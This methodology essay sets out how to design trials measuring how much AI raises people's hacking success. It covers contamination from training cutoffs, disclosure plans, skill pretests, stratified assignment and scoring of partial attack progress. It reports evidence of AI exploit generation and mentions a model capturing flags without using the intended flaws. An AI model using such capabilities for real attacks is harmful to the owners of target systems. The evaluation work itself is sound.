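*Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, limited its tasks to those from 2 March 2026 onwards, 30 days after the latest training cutoff among its models (31 January). Before each set of runs, a program checked which model the provider was serving, in case the provider had silently switched to a newer one that might have seen the tasks in training. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, as DeepSeek's model gave three different dates.

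A model may already know about a flaw that was disclosed after its training cutoff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that developers may have private access to material before its publication, and that later models can train on tasks that are new today. Agents can also look up information online. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, 28 of 124 successful runs included at least one attempt to fetch a web page. One apparent discovery was a flaw that had been public for more than two years before the model's cutoff.

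Suitable flaws are also scarce. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) could classify only three distinct flaws as published after the cutoff of a model it tested. The newest flaws are the riskiest to use, because many organisations have yet to install the patch. CyberGym included only flaws patched at least three months earlier. If a study applied both this rule and the 30-day rule, a flaw disclosed and patched on 2 March would become usable in early June.

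So far, tests have found little sign that memorisation raises scores on these tasks. In CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the flaws from before its cutoff and 12.5% of those from after it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 9.7% and 5.6%, a difference that would matter if real but could be due to chance (p = 0.13). *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) compared 58 Linux flaws from before a cutoff with 42 from after it and also found no clear effect. Samples of this size can't rule out a moderate advantage, and newer models may have memorised more.

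### Planted flaws

If researchers plant their own flaws, models can't have been trained on descriptions of them, and the researchers know how many there are to find. But planted flaws may be unnaturally easy to find. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested eight fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that cause crashes. In programs from a bug-finding contest, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted flaws but none of the 50 documented natural flaws.

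Bundt and colleagues attribute this partly to the location of the planted flaws, which tended to be close to code that the program runs often, where a fuzzer soon reaches them. Many also had a simple trigger, such as one part of the input matching a fixed number.

People and language models search differently from fuzzers, but planted code can look out of place to them too, for instance because it has machine-generated variable names. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites evidence that AI detectors do much worse on realistic flaws than on synthetic ones. If AI detects artificial code more readily than people do, planted flaws will exaggerate uplift.

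Careful piloting can at least make a task suitably difficult. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), programmers reviewed code with a planted flaw that was simple but hard to recognise. 40% of them found it, which leaves room for AI to raise or lower the rate.

Another approach is to use an old release of real software. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues gave hackers a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, so that later fixes could help identify the bugs participants found. This worked for a study without AI, but a current model's training data may include descriptions of those fixes.

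The best compromise is probably a natural flaw patched after the model's training cutoff, with its description withheld. Researchers then have a known answer that is unlikely to be in the model's training data. CyberGym included 142 flaws patched after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and an agent using that model reproduced five of them from the code alone. At that success rate, a small human trial would record mostly failures.

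### Unknown flaws and small trials

Suppose 20 people with AI and 20 without it spend a week searching current software for previously unknown flaws. Two of those with AI find one, and nobody without it does. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 30.

If AI had made no difference and the same two people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would have put both in the AI arm 24% of the time (20/40 × 19/39) and both in the same arm, AI or control, 49% of the time. The ratio of success rates is undefined because the control arm's rate is zero. With no successes in the control arm, at least five people in the AI arm would have to find a flaw for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If AI raised the success rate from 0% to 10%, the trial would need about 80 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

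Such low rates are realistic for people working without AI. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* says that specialists have often needed months or years to find an unknown flaw and build a usable exploit.

Participants who use AI may also find nothing. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a serious flaw that was 27 years old. Suppose one run in a thousand finds that flaw, and each of the 20 participants in a trial's AI arm can afford ten runs. The chance that any of them finds it is 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A participant who did would look much more successful than the others, even though the difference might be luck.

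The number of bugs found can depend more on the software than on who searches it. Nosco and colleagues divided 12 people from US Cyber Command into two teams. Each team spent one working week on two assigned programs and another on programs it chose from a list of about a thousand. The researchers then ran each team's automated tests three times. One team's tests found two or three bugs per run in the assigned programs and 23 to 40 in the programs it chose. The other team's found four and 40 to 49. If participants choose their own targets, a trial partly measures how well they choose. Some of the bugs in this study were already known, but the same problem would affect a search for new ones.

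When a trial uses unknown flaws, researchers don't know how many there are, so they can't tell whether a participant who finds nothing missed some or had none to find. They can make a rough estimate of the total from the overlap between two searches. In CyberGym, agents searched the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 found 22 unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common. If the two searches were independent and every flaw were equally easy to find, the total would be about 39 (22 × 7 ÷ 4). But both models probably found the easiest flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

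A trial can still use unknown flaws if researchers treat discoveries as case studies and base the main comparison on prepared challenges, like those in RAND's trial.

### When a participant finds a real flaw

Even a trial of known flaws can turn up new ones, so it needs a plan for reporting them too. While trying to reproduce known flaws, CyberGym's agents also triggered nine unknown ones that still affected the latest versions of the software. These had existed for at least 969 days on average.

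The participant should stop once they have enough evidence that the flaw exists. Building a more powerful exploit adds risk, and testing the flaw on anyone else's system would be an attack. The researchers should save the evidence, move the participant to another task and decide whether others can safely continue with the same target. They should also set rules in advance for scoring the interrupted attempt, because otherwise finding an important flaw could lower a participant's result.

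Like the final report, screen recordings, command logs and chat transcripts may contain enough detail to repeat the attack, so researchers should encrypt them, restrict access and remove those details before sharing any data. A commercial AI provider may also hold a copy of the chats. Participants should agree beforehand not to publish or sell what they find, and the agreement should specify who reports the flaw and who gets credit for it.

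Researchers then need to confirm the flaw and report it privately to the vendor. The CyberGym team withheld the triggering inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. Anthropic has professional testers check reports before sending them, and allows up to 135 days before it publishes details. Meanwhile, it publishes cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about a report's contents but lets Anthropic prove later that it already had the report. Researchers could also publish hashes if they want to release a trial's results before a vendor has fixed the flaw.

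A successful AI arm could produce more reports than vendors can handle. When Carlini and colleagues published their account in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Researchers should budget for experts to check reports before sending them to vendors, who would otherwise have to do that work themselves.

### What models have done on their own

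Most benchmark scores from 2025 are now out of date. The best agent in the original CyberGym tests reproduced 22% of the flaws it attempted. In CVE-Bench's results section, agents exploited up to 13% of flaws without a description and up to 25% with one, although the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a February 2026 score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the first version of CVE-Bench, in which later auditors found faults. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that older hacking benchmarks had become too easy for the leading models by July.

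*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a newer and more demanding benchmark, gave models 898 documented flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and two hours to turn each flaw into a working exploit. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. A second AI reviewed each attempt to check that the model had used the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total, so it captured nearly a third of them without using the intended flaw.

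Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that manage cryptocurrency. All became public after the models' training cutoffs, and Mythos Preview exploited each one within eight attempts. This is better evidence against memorisation than a high score on older flaws, though 12 cases from one kind of software are a narrow test.

Writing an exploit isn't always the hardest step. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find, trigger and patch 920 flaws from 139 projects. The agents were good at patching flaws but had more trouble finding and triggering them. Two months earlier, however, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A low success rate per attempt can still produce many discoveries if a company can pay for enough attempts.

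None of these tests measured uplift. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, in which Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This shows that some non-specialists can get a working exploit this way, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many tried. The engineers also worked for the model's developer and probably knew far more about running agents than most novices.

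A novice would also have to decide which of the model's findings were real. A crash can confirm a memory error, but other flaws, such as a missing permission check, may not produce such a clear sign. Anthropic used another agent to filter reports and then paid experts to check the most serious ones. AISI used AI to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes and got more conclusive results from methods that took more human work. This is weak evidence that a person's skill can still affect what a model finds.

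## Measuring hacking skill and sorting participants

Researchers have to measure participants' hacking skill before assigning them to arms if they want to find out how much that skill still matters when AI does part of the work. Hacking skill varies so much that it can easily hide the effect of AI. Wan and colleagues report that the 31 novices in Meta's study completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it. That is a difference of less than a quarter of a phase per person, while each novice could have completed anywhere from zero to four phases.

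Policymakers also need to know who AI helps, because turning beginners into competent attackers increases the number of attackers, while helping professionals puts better-defended targets at risk. A skill test after the trial can't reliably separate beginners from professionals, because people in the AI arm may have learned from the model by then.

### Seven ways to measure skill

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | How it fails |
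|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | Current duties | One question | One title covers very different work, and hobbyists have none |
| Years of experience | Exposure to the field | One question | Ten years of routine work may teach little about attacking |
| Certificate | Passing an exam on a set syllabus | Checking a document | Misses skilled people who never took the exam |
| Self-rating | Confidence and familiarity with tools | A minute or two | People judge themselves by different standards |
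| Contest rank | Solving puzzles under time pressure | Checking a public record | Depends on teammates and, increasingly, on AI |
| Knowledge quiz | Facts and concepts | 5 to 45 minutes | Knowing a fact differs from using it |
| Timed practical pretest | Performance on a small hacking task | Often an hour or more, plus a target | Covers few skills and gives participants practice |

Wan and colleagues asked volunteers about professional hacking work, contests and certificates, and used their answers together to identify experts. They classed everyone else as a novice, whatever their job. Even the novices had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, which would exclude many people other studies call novices.

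Self-ratings predicted performance poorly in a direct test. Švábenský and Vykopal (2017), in *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games*, gave 67 students and professionals a short quiz before a hacking game and asked them to rate their experience with three hacking tools. Among the 47 who played the first game, five quiz questions explained 17% of the variation in game scores, or 31% when the quiz scoring also accounted for how sure players were of each answer. Self-ratings explained less than 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

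The quiz and self-rating together took at most eight minutes, but the quiz for a second game failed to predict scores. Of the 20 players, 16 got at least three of its four questions right, so it barely distinguished between them. Persistence also affects performance. One player in the first game had a perfect quiz score but gave up on the second level within six minutes. Another rated their own experience at zero and got two quiz questions right, but finished five of the six levels.

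A longer quiz can be more reliable if people take it seriously. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) validated a 25-question test that took students about 45 minutes. The researchers discarded results from 220 of the 574 students who started it, because those students either didn't finish or spent less than 15 minutes on it, about the time needed just to read the questions. The test covers material from an introductory course, so it would probably be too easy for ranking professionals.

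Poulsen and colleagues knew of no scientific study of how well the common certification exams work. Many of these exams mostly test knowledge, but the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam is a 24-hour practical test of penetration testing. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) has since compared OSCP with a purpose-built practical pretest. The GAMBiT project screened 269 candidates for its range experiments and ended up with 61 qualified participants. Certificate holders got further in the two-day attack (p = 0.002). Pretest scores correlated with progress at 0.344 and explained 5.2% of the variation beyond what the certificate explained. A certificate is therefore an easy first filter, and a pretest can find capable people who don't have one.

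The pretest might predict better in a trial that includes beginners, because correlations shrink when participants are similar and GAMBiT had already excluded weak candidates. If pretest scores varied 1.5 times as much in an unscreened group, the standard correction would raise the correlation to about 0.48.

Research on other jobs also supports using practical tests. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) cites a 1998 review in which samples of actual work were the best single predictor of job performance, with a correlation of 0.54. The Swedish test it evaluates, however, is a three-hour written test. The general enrolment test alone explained 20% of the variation in conscripts' course scores, and adding the written test raised this to 34%, but only 27 conscripts had finished the course.

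A practical pretest should resemble the trial's tasks without teaching the solutions. In an experiment described by IARPA, each challenge had two versions that shared similar objectives but differed enough to limit the effect of learning. Researchers could use one version as the pretest and the other in the trial.

### The trouble with counting techniques

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) suggests that counting the ATT&CK catalogue techniques in a person's activity logs is no longer a reliable way to infer skill when attackers have AI. The company studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

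*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic summarised each account's activity, matched the summary to ATT&CK techniques and gave the account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score and accounted for about 7% of its variation. The operator of an espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had more. That operator stood out for building software that let the model carry out many stages of an attack with little human input.

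These accounts are not a random sample of attackers, because Anthropic had caught them all and chose those with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic also judged users' skill partly from activity in which they already had AI, so the study can't show how far apart the groups would have been without AI. But if a novice's agent can produce almost as many techniques as an expert's, a trial that measured skill by the number of techniques would put people in the wrong groups.

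Counts of logged actions may be a poor guide to skill even without AI. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 GAMBiT participants, whom the project had sorted into expert and open divisions. A participant's division did not predict how many actions their logs contained (p = 0.58). Kim and colleagues conclude that technique choice may depend more on habits of thought than on expertise. Their model supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested whether experts took more actions overall, not whether they chose different ones. The counts also came from intrusion alerts, and a careful expert may set off fewer of those.

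### Stratified assignment, step by step

Suppose a trial has 40 participants, eight of them experienced, and researchers randomly assign 20 to each arm without considering skill. There is a 24% chance that one arm gets at least six of the experienced people. If experienced people succeed 80% of the time and novices 10%, an arm with six experienced people would have an expected success rate of 31% and the other arm 17%, a gap of 14 percentage points even if AI has no effect.

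Stratified assignment prevents this:

1. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers choose the skill measure and the cut-offs between bands.
2. Every participant takes the pretest without AI, and the researchers use the score to place them in a band.
3. For each band, a computer makes a list of places in blocks of four. Each block has two places in the AI arm and two in the control arm, in random order.
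4. Each new participant gets the next place on their band's list. The staff who enrol people can't see the list, so they can't steer a promising candidate towards one arm.
5. In the analysis, the researchers compare the arms within each band and then combine the results, giving larger bands more weight.

In the example, the eight experienced people fill two blocks, so each arm gets four. If the last block in a band is incomplete, the arms differ by at most two people in that band. But with too many bands, most blocks would be incomplete and the imbalances could add up. Two to four bands are usually enough for a trial of this size.

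Researchers can take the idea further with matched pairs. They rank everyone by pretest score, pair neighbours and randomly assign one member of each pair to each group. The 40-person trial in *Beyond Automation* did much the same with testing experience. Pairing keeps the groups closely balanced even in a small trial, but researchers need everyone's score before they can assign anyone. If one person drops out, a strictly paired analysis also excludes their partner's data.

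### Adjusting for the pretest

People within a band still differ in skill. Researchers can account for this by including the pretest score in the analysis:

outcome = a + b × AI + c × pretest + error

Here AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the control arm, and b is the estimated uplift. The model in effect compares each person's result with what their pretest predicted. If r is the correlation between pretest and outcome within each arm, then

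variance left after adjustment ≈ (1 − r²) × original variance

Adjusting for a pretest that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome leaves 64% of the variance. The width of the confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval becomes 20% narrower. A trial with 64 participants would be about as precise as an unadjusted trial with 100. Pairing participants with identical pretest scores would improve precision by the same amount, so adjustment adds little to a trial that already uses closely matched pairs.

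Few of the measures above come near 0.6:

| Measure | r² | Participants needed for the precision of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, first game | below 0.07 | more than 93 |
| GAMBiT's practical pretest | 0.12 | 88 |
| Five-question quiz, first game | 0.17 | 83 |
| The same quiz with confidence ratings | 0.31 | 69 |
| A pretest with r = 0.6 | 0.36 | 64 |

The table doesn't show that a quiz is better than a practical test, because the quiz-takers ranged from school pupils to professionals, while GAMBiT's attackers had all passed a screening. A similar quiz also failed in the second game.

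A pretest's value depends partly on its length. If the pretest takes one hour and the main attempt takes eight, the pretest saves participant time overall when r² is above 1/9, or r above about 0.33. GAMBiT's correlation would barely meet that threshold. But if participants are scarce, as professionals usually are, even a small gain may make the extra hour worthwhile.

Researchers should choose the adjustment in advance, so they can't try several and report the most favourable result. They should adjust only for things measured before assignment. Adjusting for the number of commands participants ran during the trial, for example, could remove part of AI's effect, because AI may have changed that number.

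### Skill at using AI

Good hackers are not necessarily good at working with a model. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. Agents may reduce this problem, but using them takes other skills. Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical people may still find installing and running an agent daunting.

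If researchers measure only hacking skill, they may mistake the effects of skill at using AI for effects of hacking skill. For example, if a trial's novices are students who use chatbots every day and its professionals rarely use them, the novices might gain more from AI because they write better requests and notice more of its errors.

Tang and colleagues used the number of security challenges people said they had solved with AI, which mixes hacking skill with skill at using AI. A better measure of AI skill might be a short practical exercise unrelated to hacking, in which everyone uses the same model to repair a program and has to catch a mistake in the model's advice. All participants would take it before being assigned to an arm, so that researchers could compare people of similar AI skill.

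### Does AI help the weakest most?

Whether AI helps novices or professionals more can depend on the scale used to measure improvement. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and professionals' from 50% to 70%. Novices triple their rate while professionals improve theirs by a factor of 1.4, but professionals gain 20 percentage points and novices only 10. If skill follows a bell curve, the two groups improve about equally, by 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. Percentage points are usually the most useful scale for forecasting the number of successful attacks.

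A larger estimated gain for novices doesn't establish that AI helps them more than it helps professionals. Suppose novices gain 20 points and professionals gain 8, each with a standard error of 8. Only the novices' gain is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gains differ. The difference between them is 12 points, with a standard error of √(8² + 8²), or about 11. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 34, which includes zero, so the groups may have gained equally.

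None of the trials so far has established such a difference. The estimates of 18 and 5 points by Aguirre and colleagues are too uncertain to do so. Wan and colleagues tested the effect separately for novices (p = 0.34) and experts (p = 0.75). If the two estimates were equally precise and the effect for experts was negative, a test of the difference would give p ≈ 0.37.

Accounts of the NeuroGrid contest conflict over which teams gained most from AI. The AI teams' advantage was smaller among the top 5% of teams, which suggests that weaker teams gained more. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The top 5% were the teams that did best in the contest itself, and AI may have put some of them there. Hack The Box found the largest advantage, a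 ratio of 3.89, on medium-difficulty challenges and recommends giving AI to mid-career staff first. The result doesn't support that recommendation, because a challenge's difficulty doesn't measure the skill of the people attempting it.

Che and colleagues found that, among participants who completed tasks both with and without AI-generated code, those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. If participants were ranked by the same scores used in the comparison, the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if the code was useless.

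Sorting participants by their scores on a first attempt can make AI appear to narrow the gap between weak and strong participants when it doesn't, because of regression to the mean. Suppose AI has no effect, and eight people attempt a task first without it and then with it. Four are skilled enough to complete two steps on average, and the other four average four steps. Luck adds or subtracts one step with equal probability. In a typical first attempt, two people complete one step, four complete three and two complete five. The two weakest performers had low skill and bad luck, and the two strongest had high skill and good luck. In the second attempt, luck averages out in each pair, so the weakest pair averages two steps and the strongest pair four. The gap has shrunk from four steps to two, and AI appears to have closed half of it.

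More generally, if AI has no effect and scores are equally spread out in both attempts, the gap shrinks by about 1 − r, where r is now the correlation between the two attempts. A correlation of 0.53 would be enough to shrink it by 47%. That is plausible for short hacking tasks, since even the three-hour Swedish test had a correlation of only 0.60 when conscripts retook it after their training, though what they learned during it probably lowered the correlation. Regression to the mean doesn't affect the average gain of 0.88 steps that Che and colleagues found, because that estimate doesn't depend on sorting people by their results.

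An independent pretest would fix the problem. Suppose the eight people took a pretest with the same mix of skill and luck, and researchers ranked them only by that score. The two lowest scorers would average two steps both with and without AI, because their bad luck on the pretest wouldn't carry over to either attempt, so the estimated gain would correctly be zero. A noisy pretest still puts some people in the wrong group, which makes real differences between groups look smaller, but it doesn't create a false gain. Without a pretest, researchers could have some participants attempt two tasks without AI, measure how much the gap between low and high scorers narrows, and subtract that from the narrowing seen with AI.

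## Scoring partial progress through an attack

Even a well-balanced trial produces little information if researchers record only whether each participant finished. For example, if 50 people in each arm attack a four-stage target and few reach the end, the results don't show how many stages the others completed.

| Furthest stage passed | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| Stage 1 | 15 | 15 |
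| Stage 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Stage 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Stage 4 (the objective) | 1 | 3 |

If researchers count only completed attacks, the AI arm has three successes and the control arm has one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). If they count the stages completed in the same attempts, the AI arm averages 1.58 and the control arm 1.02, a gain of 0.56 stages (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.00). All-or-nothing scoring gives a zero both to someone who stopped one stage short and to someone who never got in.

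Every novice in the Meta study by Wan and colleagues would have scored zero in both hours under a rule that credits only completed attacks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. All seven came out before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step company range, so only a count of steps could show whether newer models were doing better on that range.

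Partial progress can favor a different arm of a trial than the final result does. In the wet-lab trial, slightly fewer people completed the workflow with AI than without it. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones. A statistical model of the furthest step each person reached gives suggestive but not conclusive evidence that AI helped, with a probability between 81% and 96% depending on the task.

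Scoring partial progress is still unusual in tests of hacking agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) identifies only four benchmarks that give credit for milestones or stages.

### Building a stage score

A good criterion describes something graders can confirm from a log, such as "ran a command as an administrator on the file server". "Looked for weaknesses" is too vague. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of why AI systems fail at penetration testing, defines its milestones as the minimal states an attacker has to reach, without prescribing the commands. It maps the milestones for each of its 20 tasks to a shared set of phases so researchers can compare where attempts fail on different targets.

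The benchmark *AutoPenBench* (2024) defines detailed milestones as descriptions of expected commands. A language model searches the log for the step that achieved each milestone, which gives a progress score from 0 to 1. A human participant who got the same result with a different tool could lose credit. Where possible, researchers should check criteria against the target's own logs, which don't depend on how a participant worked.

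People may also take a different route through the network. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes its checkpoints from published solutions to challenges that each have a single path, so a simple ordered list is enough. The eleven milestones in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) include parallel paths, since an attacker may move to other machines and try to escalate privileges at the same time, and may find passwords at any point. A participant who guesses an administrator's password may never need to escalate privileges. They should receive credit for the skipped stage if the score is meant to show how far people got, but not if it is meant to show who can escalate privileges.

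Researchers should also fix the weights before the trial. *PentestJudge* (2025), a method for grading AI penetration testers, divides a test into yes-or-no requirements and combines them using weights that the designer chooses. The choice of weights can reverse a result. In the wet-lab trial, the control arm would score slightly higher if only completing the workflow counted, but the AI arm would score higher if every step had equal weight.

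For unclear cases, two raters should judge the logs separately, without knowing which arm the participant was in. Removing chat windows from the recordings helps hide the arm, though a rater may still recognise AI-written code. Researchers should report how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance. Cohen's kappa measures this on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater passes 80% of cases, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

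### Stages, steps or points

The furthest stage reached is the simplest score for a chain with a clear order. But stages are rarely equally far apart, since a foothold might take ten minutes and the next stage six hours. An average of stage numbers treats those gaps as equal. The wet-lab researchers avoided this with an ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the steps:

log odds of getting at least as far as step k = aₖ + b × AI

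Here aₖ reflects how hard step k is to reach, and eᵇ is the factor by which AI multiplies the odds of reaching it. Under the model's assumptions, this factor is the same for every step. The common-language effect size that Che and colleagues used also depends only on order. In the four-stage example it is 0.64, counting ties as half.

A count of completed steps, which Che and colleagues used to measure a gain of 0.88 steps, gives participants credit for later work even if they skipped a step. But the count depends on how finely the designers divided each stage. If they split reconnaissance into ten steps and everything after it into five, the count mostly measures reconnaissance.

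Scoring by severity suits tests in which participants report many separate flaws, as in *Beyond Automation*. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. They added points for technical complexity. The person with the most severity points, 64, came fourth overall, while the winner had 44. If complexity points had been given less than about 44% of their actual weight, the person with 64 would have won. Four low-severity flaws earned as many severity points as one critical flaw, so the total doesn't show how far into a network someone got.

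### Who reaches the second stage

Researchers who score each stage may want to compare the arms among only the participants who reached a given stage. Random assignment doesn't make that comparison fair, as a hypothetical trial shows.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Passed stage 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Passed stage 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Stage 2 pass rate among those who reached it | 50% | 43% |

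AI raises overall success at stage 2 from 20% to 30%, but the pass rate among those who reach stage 2 falls from 50% to 43%.

This can happen even if AI harms nobody. Ignore chance for the moment, and suppose AI never causes anyone to fail stage 1. The 70 people in the AI arm who passed it then include 40 who would have passed anyway and 30 who passed only because of AI. These 30 are probably weaker hackers. AI's effect at stage 2 depends on how many of them would have passed that stage without its help:

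- If ten would have passed, the arm would have had 30 successes anyway (20 + 10), so AI made no difference at stage 2.
- If three would have passed, the arm would have had 23 successes, so AI added seven.
- If fifteen would have passed, the arm would have had 35 successes, so AI cost five.

The trial's data fit all three cases. For the 40 people who would have reached stage 2 with or without AI, AI's effect could be anywhere from −50 percentage points, if all 30 successes came from the people AI had helped through stage 1, to +25 percentage points, if all 30 came from the original 40.

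The fair comparison includes everyone assigned to each arm, 30 of 100 against 20 of 100. It measures the effect of having AI from the start, not the effect on stage 2 alone. The wet-lab trial had a similar problem because participants needed a successful cell culture before they could attempt virus production. More participants in the AI arm had one (69% against 55%), and the researchers warn that such prerequisites prevent them from isolating AI's effect on individual tasks.

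An ordinal regression doesn't solve this. In the invented trial, AI multiplies the odds of passing stage 1 by 3.5 and the odds of passing stage 2 by 1.7, but the regression would estimate a single factor between the two.

### Onboarding and execution

Aguirre and colleagues call the RAND novices' larger gains on the first questions "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, where AI improves performance on every task.

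Larger gains at the start don't by themselves show whether AI helps at every stage or only at the first. Suppose that 40% of the people who reach each stage pass it without AI. The table shows the share of all participants who get past each stage if AI raises that pass rate to 55% at every stage, or only at stage 1.

| Stage | Control arm | AI helps at every stage | AI helps only at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
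| 1 | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 16% | 30% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 9% |
| 4 | 3% | 9% | 4% |

When AI helps equally at every stage, the uplift still shrinks from 15 percentage points at the start to about 7, because fewer people remain to benefit. When AI helps only at stage 1, the uplift shrinks from 15 points to 1.

The ratio between the arms is more informative. It grows from 1.4 to 3.6 if AI keeps helping and stays at 1.4 if it doesn't. But if AI brings weaker hackers into the later stages, the ratio will grow more slowly even when AI helps throughout. Comparing only those who reached each question would reintroduce the selection problem. Early help can also affect later stages indirectly, since a participant who passes stage 1 two hours sooner has two more of the eight hours for the later stages. RAND's result is therefore better evidence that AI helped novices get started than that it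 did little for them afterwards.

Researchers could separate the two by starting a random half of each arm at stage 2, with a foothold and a briefing on what an attacker would know by then. Comparing these late starters between arms would show how much AI helps with that stage. The drawback is that detecting a rise in their success rate from 40% to 50% with 80% probability would take nearly 400 late starters in each arm.

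Alternatively, all participants could start at the beginning, with a time limit for each stage. Anyone who hadn't finished a stage by its limit would fail it and receive what they needed to start the next. Researchers could then compare the arms at every stage with all participants included, although those who had just failed a stage might be discouraged.

A third design gives everyone AI for stage 1, then randomly withdraws it from half of those who pass. The difference in stage 2 results between the two halves is the execution uplift among people who passed stage 1 with AI. This is the relevant group if real attackers have AI from the start.

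### Stage estimates in risk models

Forecasters use stage estimates to judge how likely a whole attack is to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure, which Murray and colleagues applied to their nine attack scenarios. They listed the ATT&CK tactics that each attack requires and estimated the chance of success at each without AI. They then estimated how these chances would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. The probability that an attack succeeds is

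P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

where P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of succeeding at the second tactic after succeeding at the first. The result goes into their formula for expected harm as the chance that an attempt succeeds. To show the uncertainty, Murray and colleagues repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from the ranges the experts gave.

Every listed tactic has to succeed, and partial success doesn't count. Murray and colleagues accept this simplification to keep the number of estimates manageable. Conditioning only on the previous tactic is exact if attackers must complete all the earlier tactics to reach the next one, but it is an approximation if they can skip some.

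These models don't assume that stages are independent, an assumption that can cause large errors. Suppose half of all attackers pass each of six stages 90% of the time and the other half pass each stage 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 70%, so if the stages were independent, 12% of attackers would finish all six. In fact, 27% would finish, because the skilled half do well at every stage. In planning the wet-lab trial, researchers expected success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% without AI on the three main tasks. If the tasks were independent, 13% of participants would complete all three, but the researchers planned for 18.8% because they assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production.

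When an attacker can choose between routes, assuming independence overstates the chance of success instead. If two techniques each work 30% of the time and the attacker can try both, Murray and colleagues' formula for independent techniques gives a 51% chance that at least one works (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the same people fail at both, the chance is 30%.

Late starters would also test whether success at stage 2 is independent of success at stage 1. In the invented trial, half of the control participants who reached stage 2 unaided passed it. If only 35% of randomly chosen late starters in the control arm passed, that would suggest that stage 1 had filtered out weaker hackers. A modeller needs to know this before combining figures from different sources. Multiplying the AI arm's 70% pass rate at stage 1 by the control arm's 50% at stage 2 would predict 35% success overall, but the AI arm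 achieved 30%.

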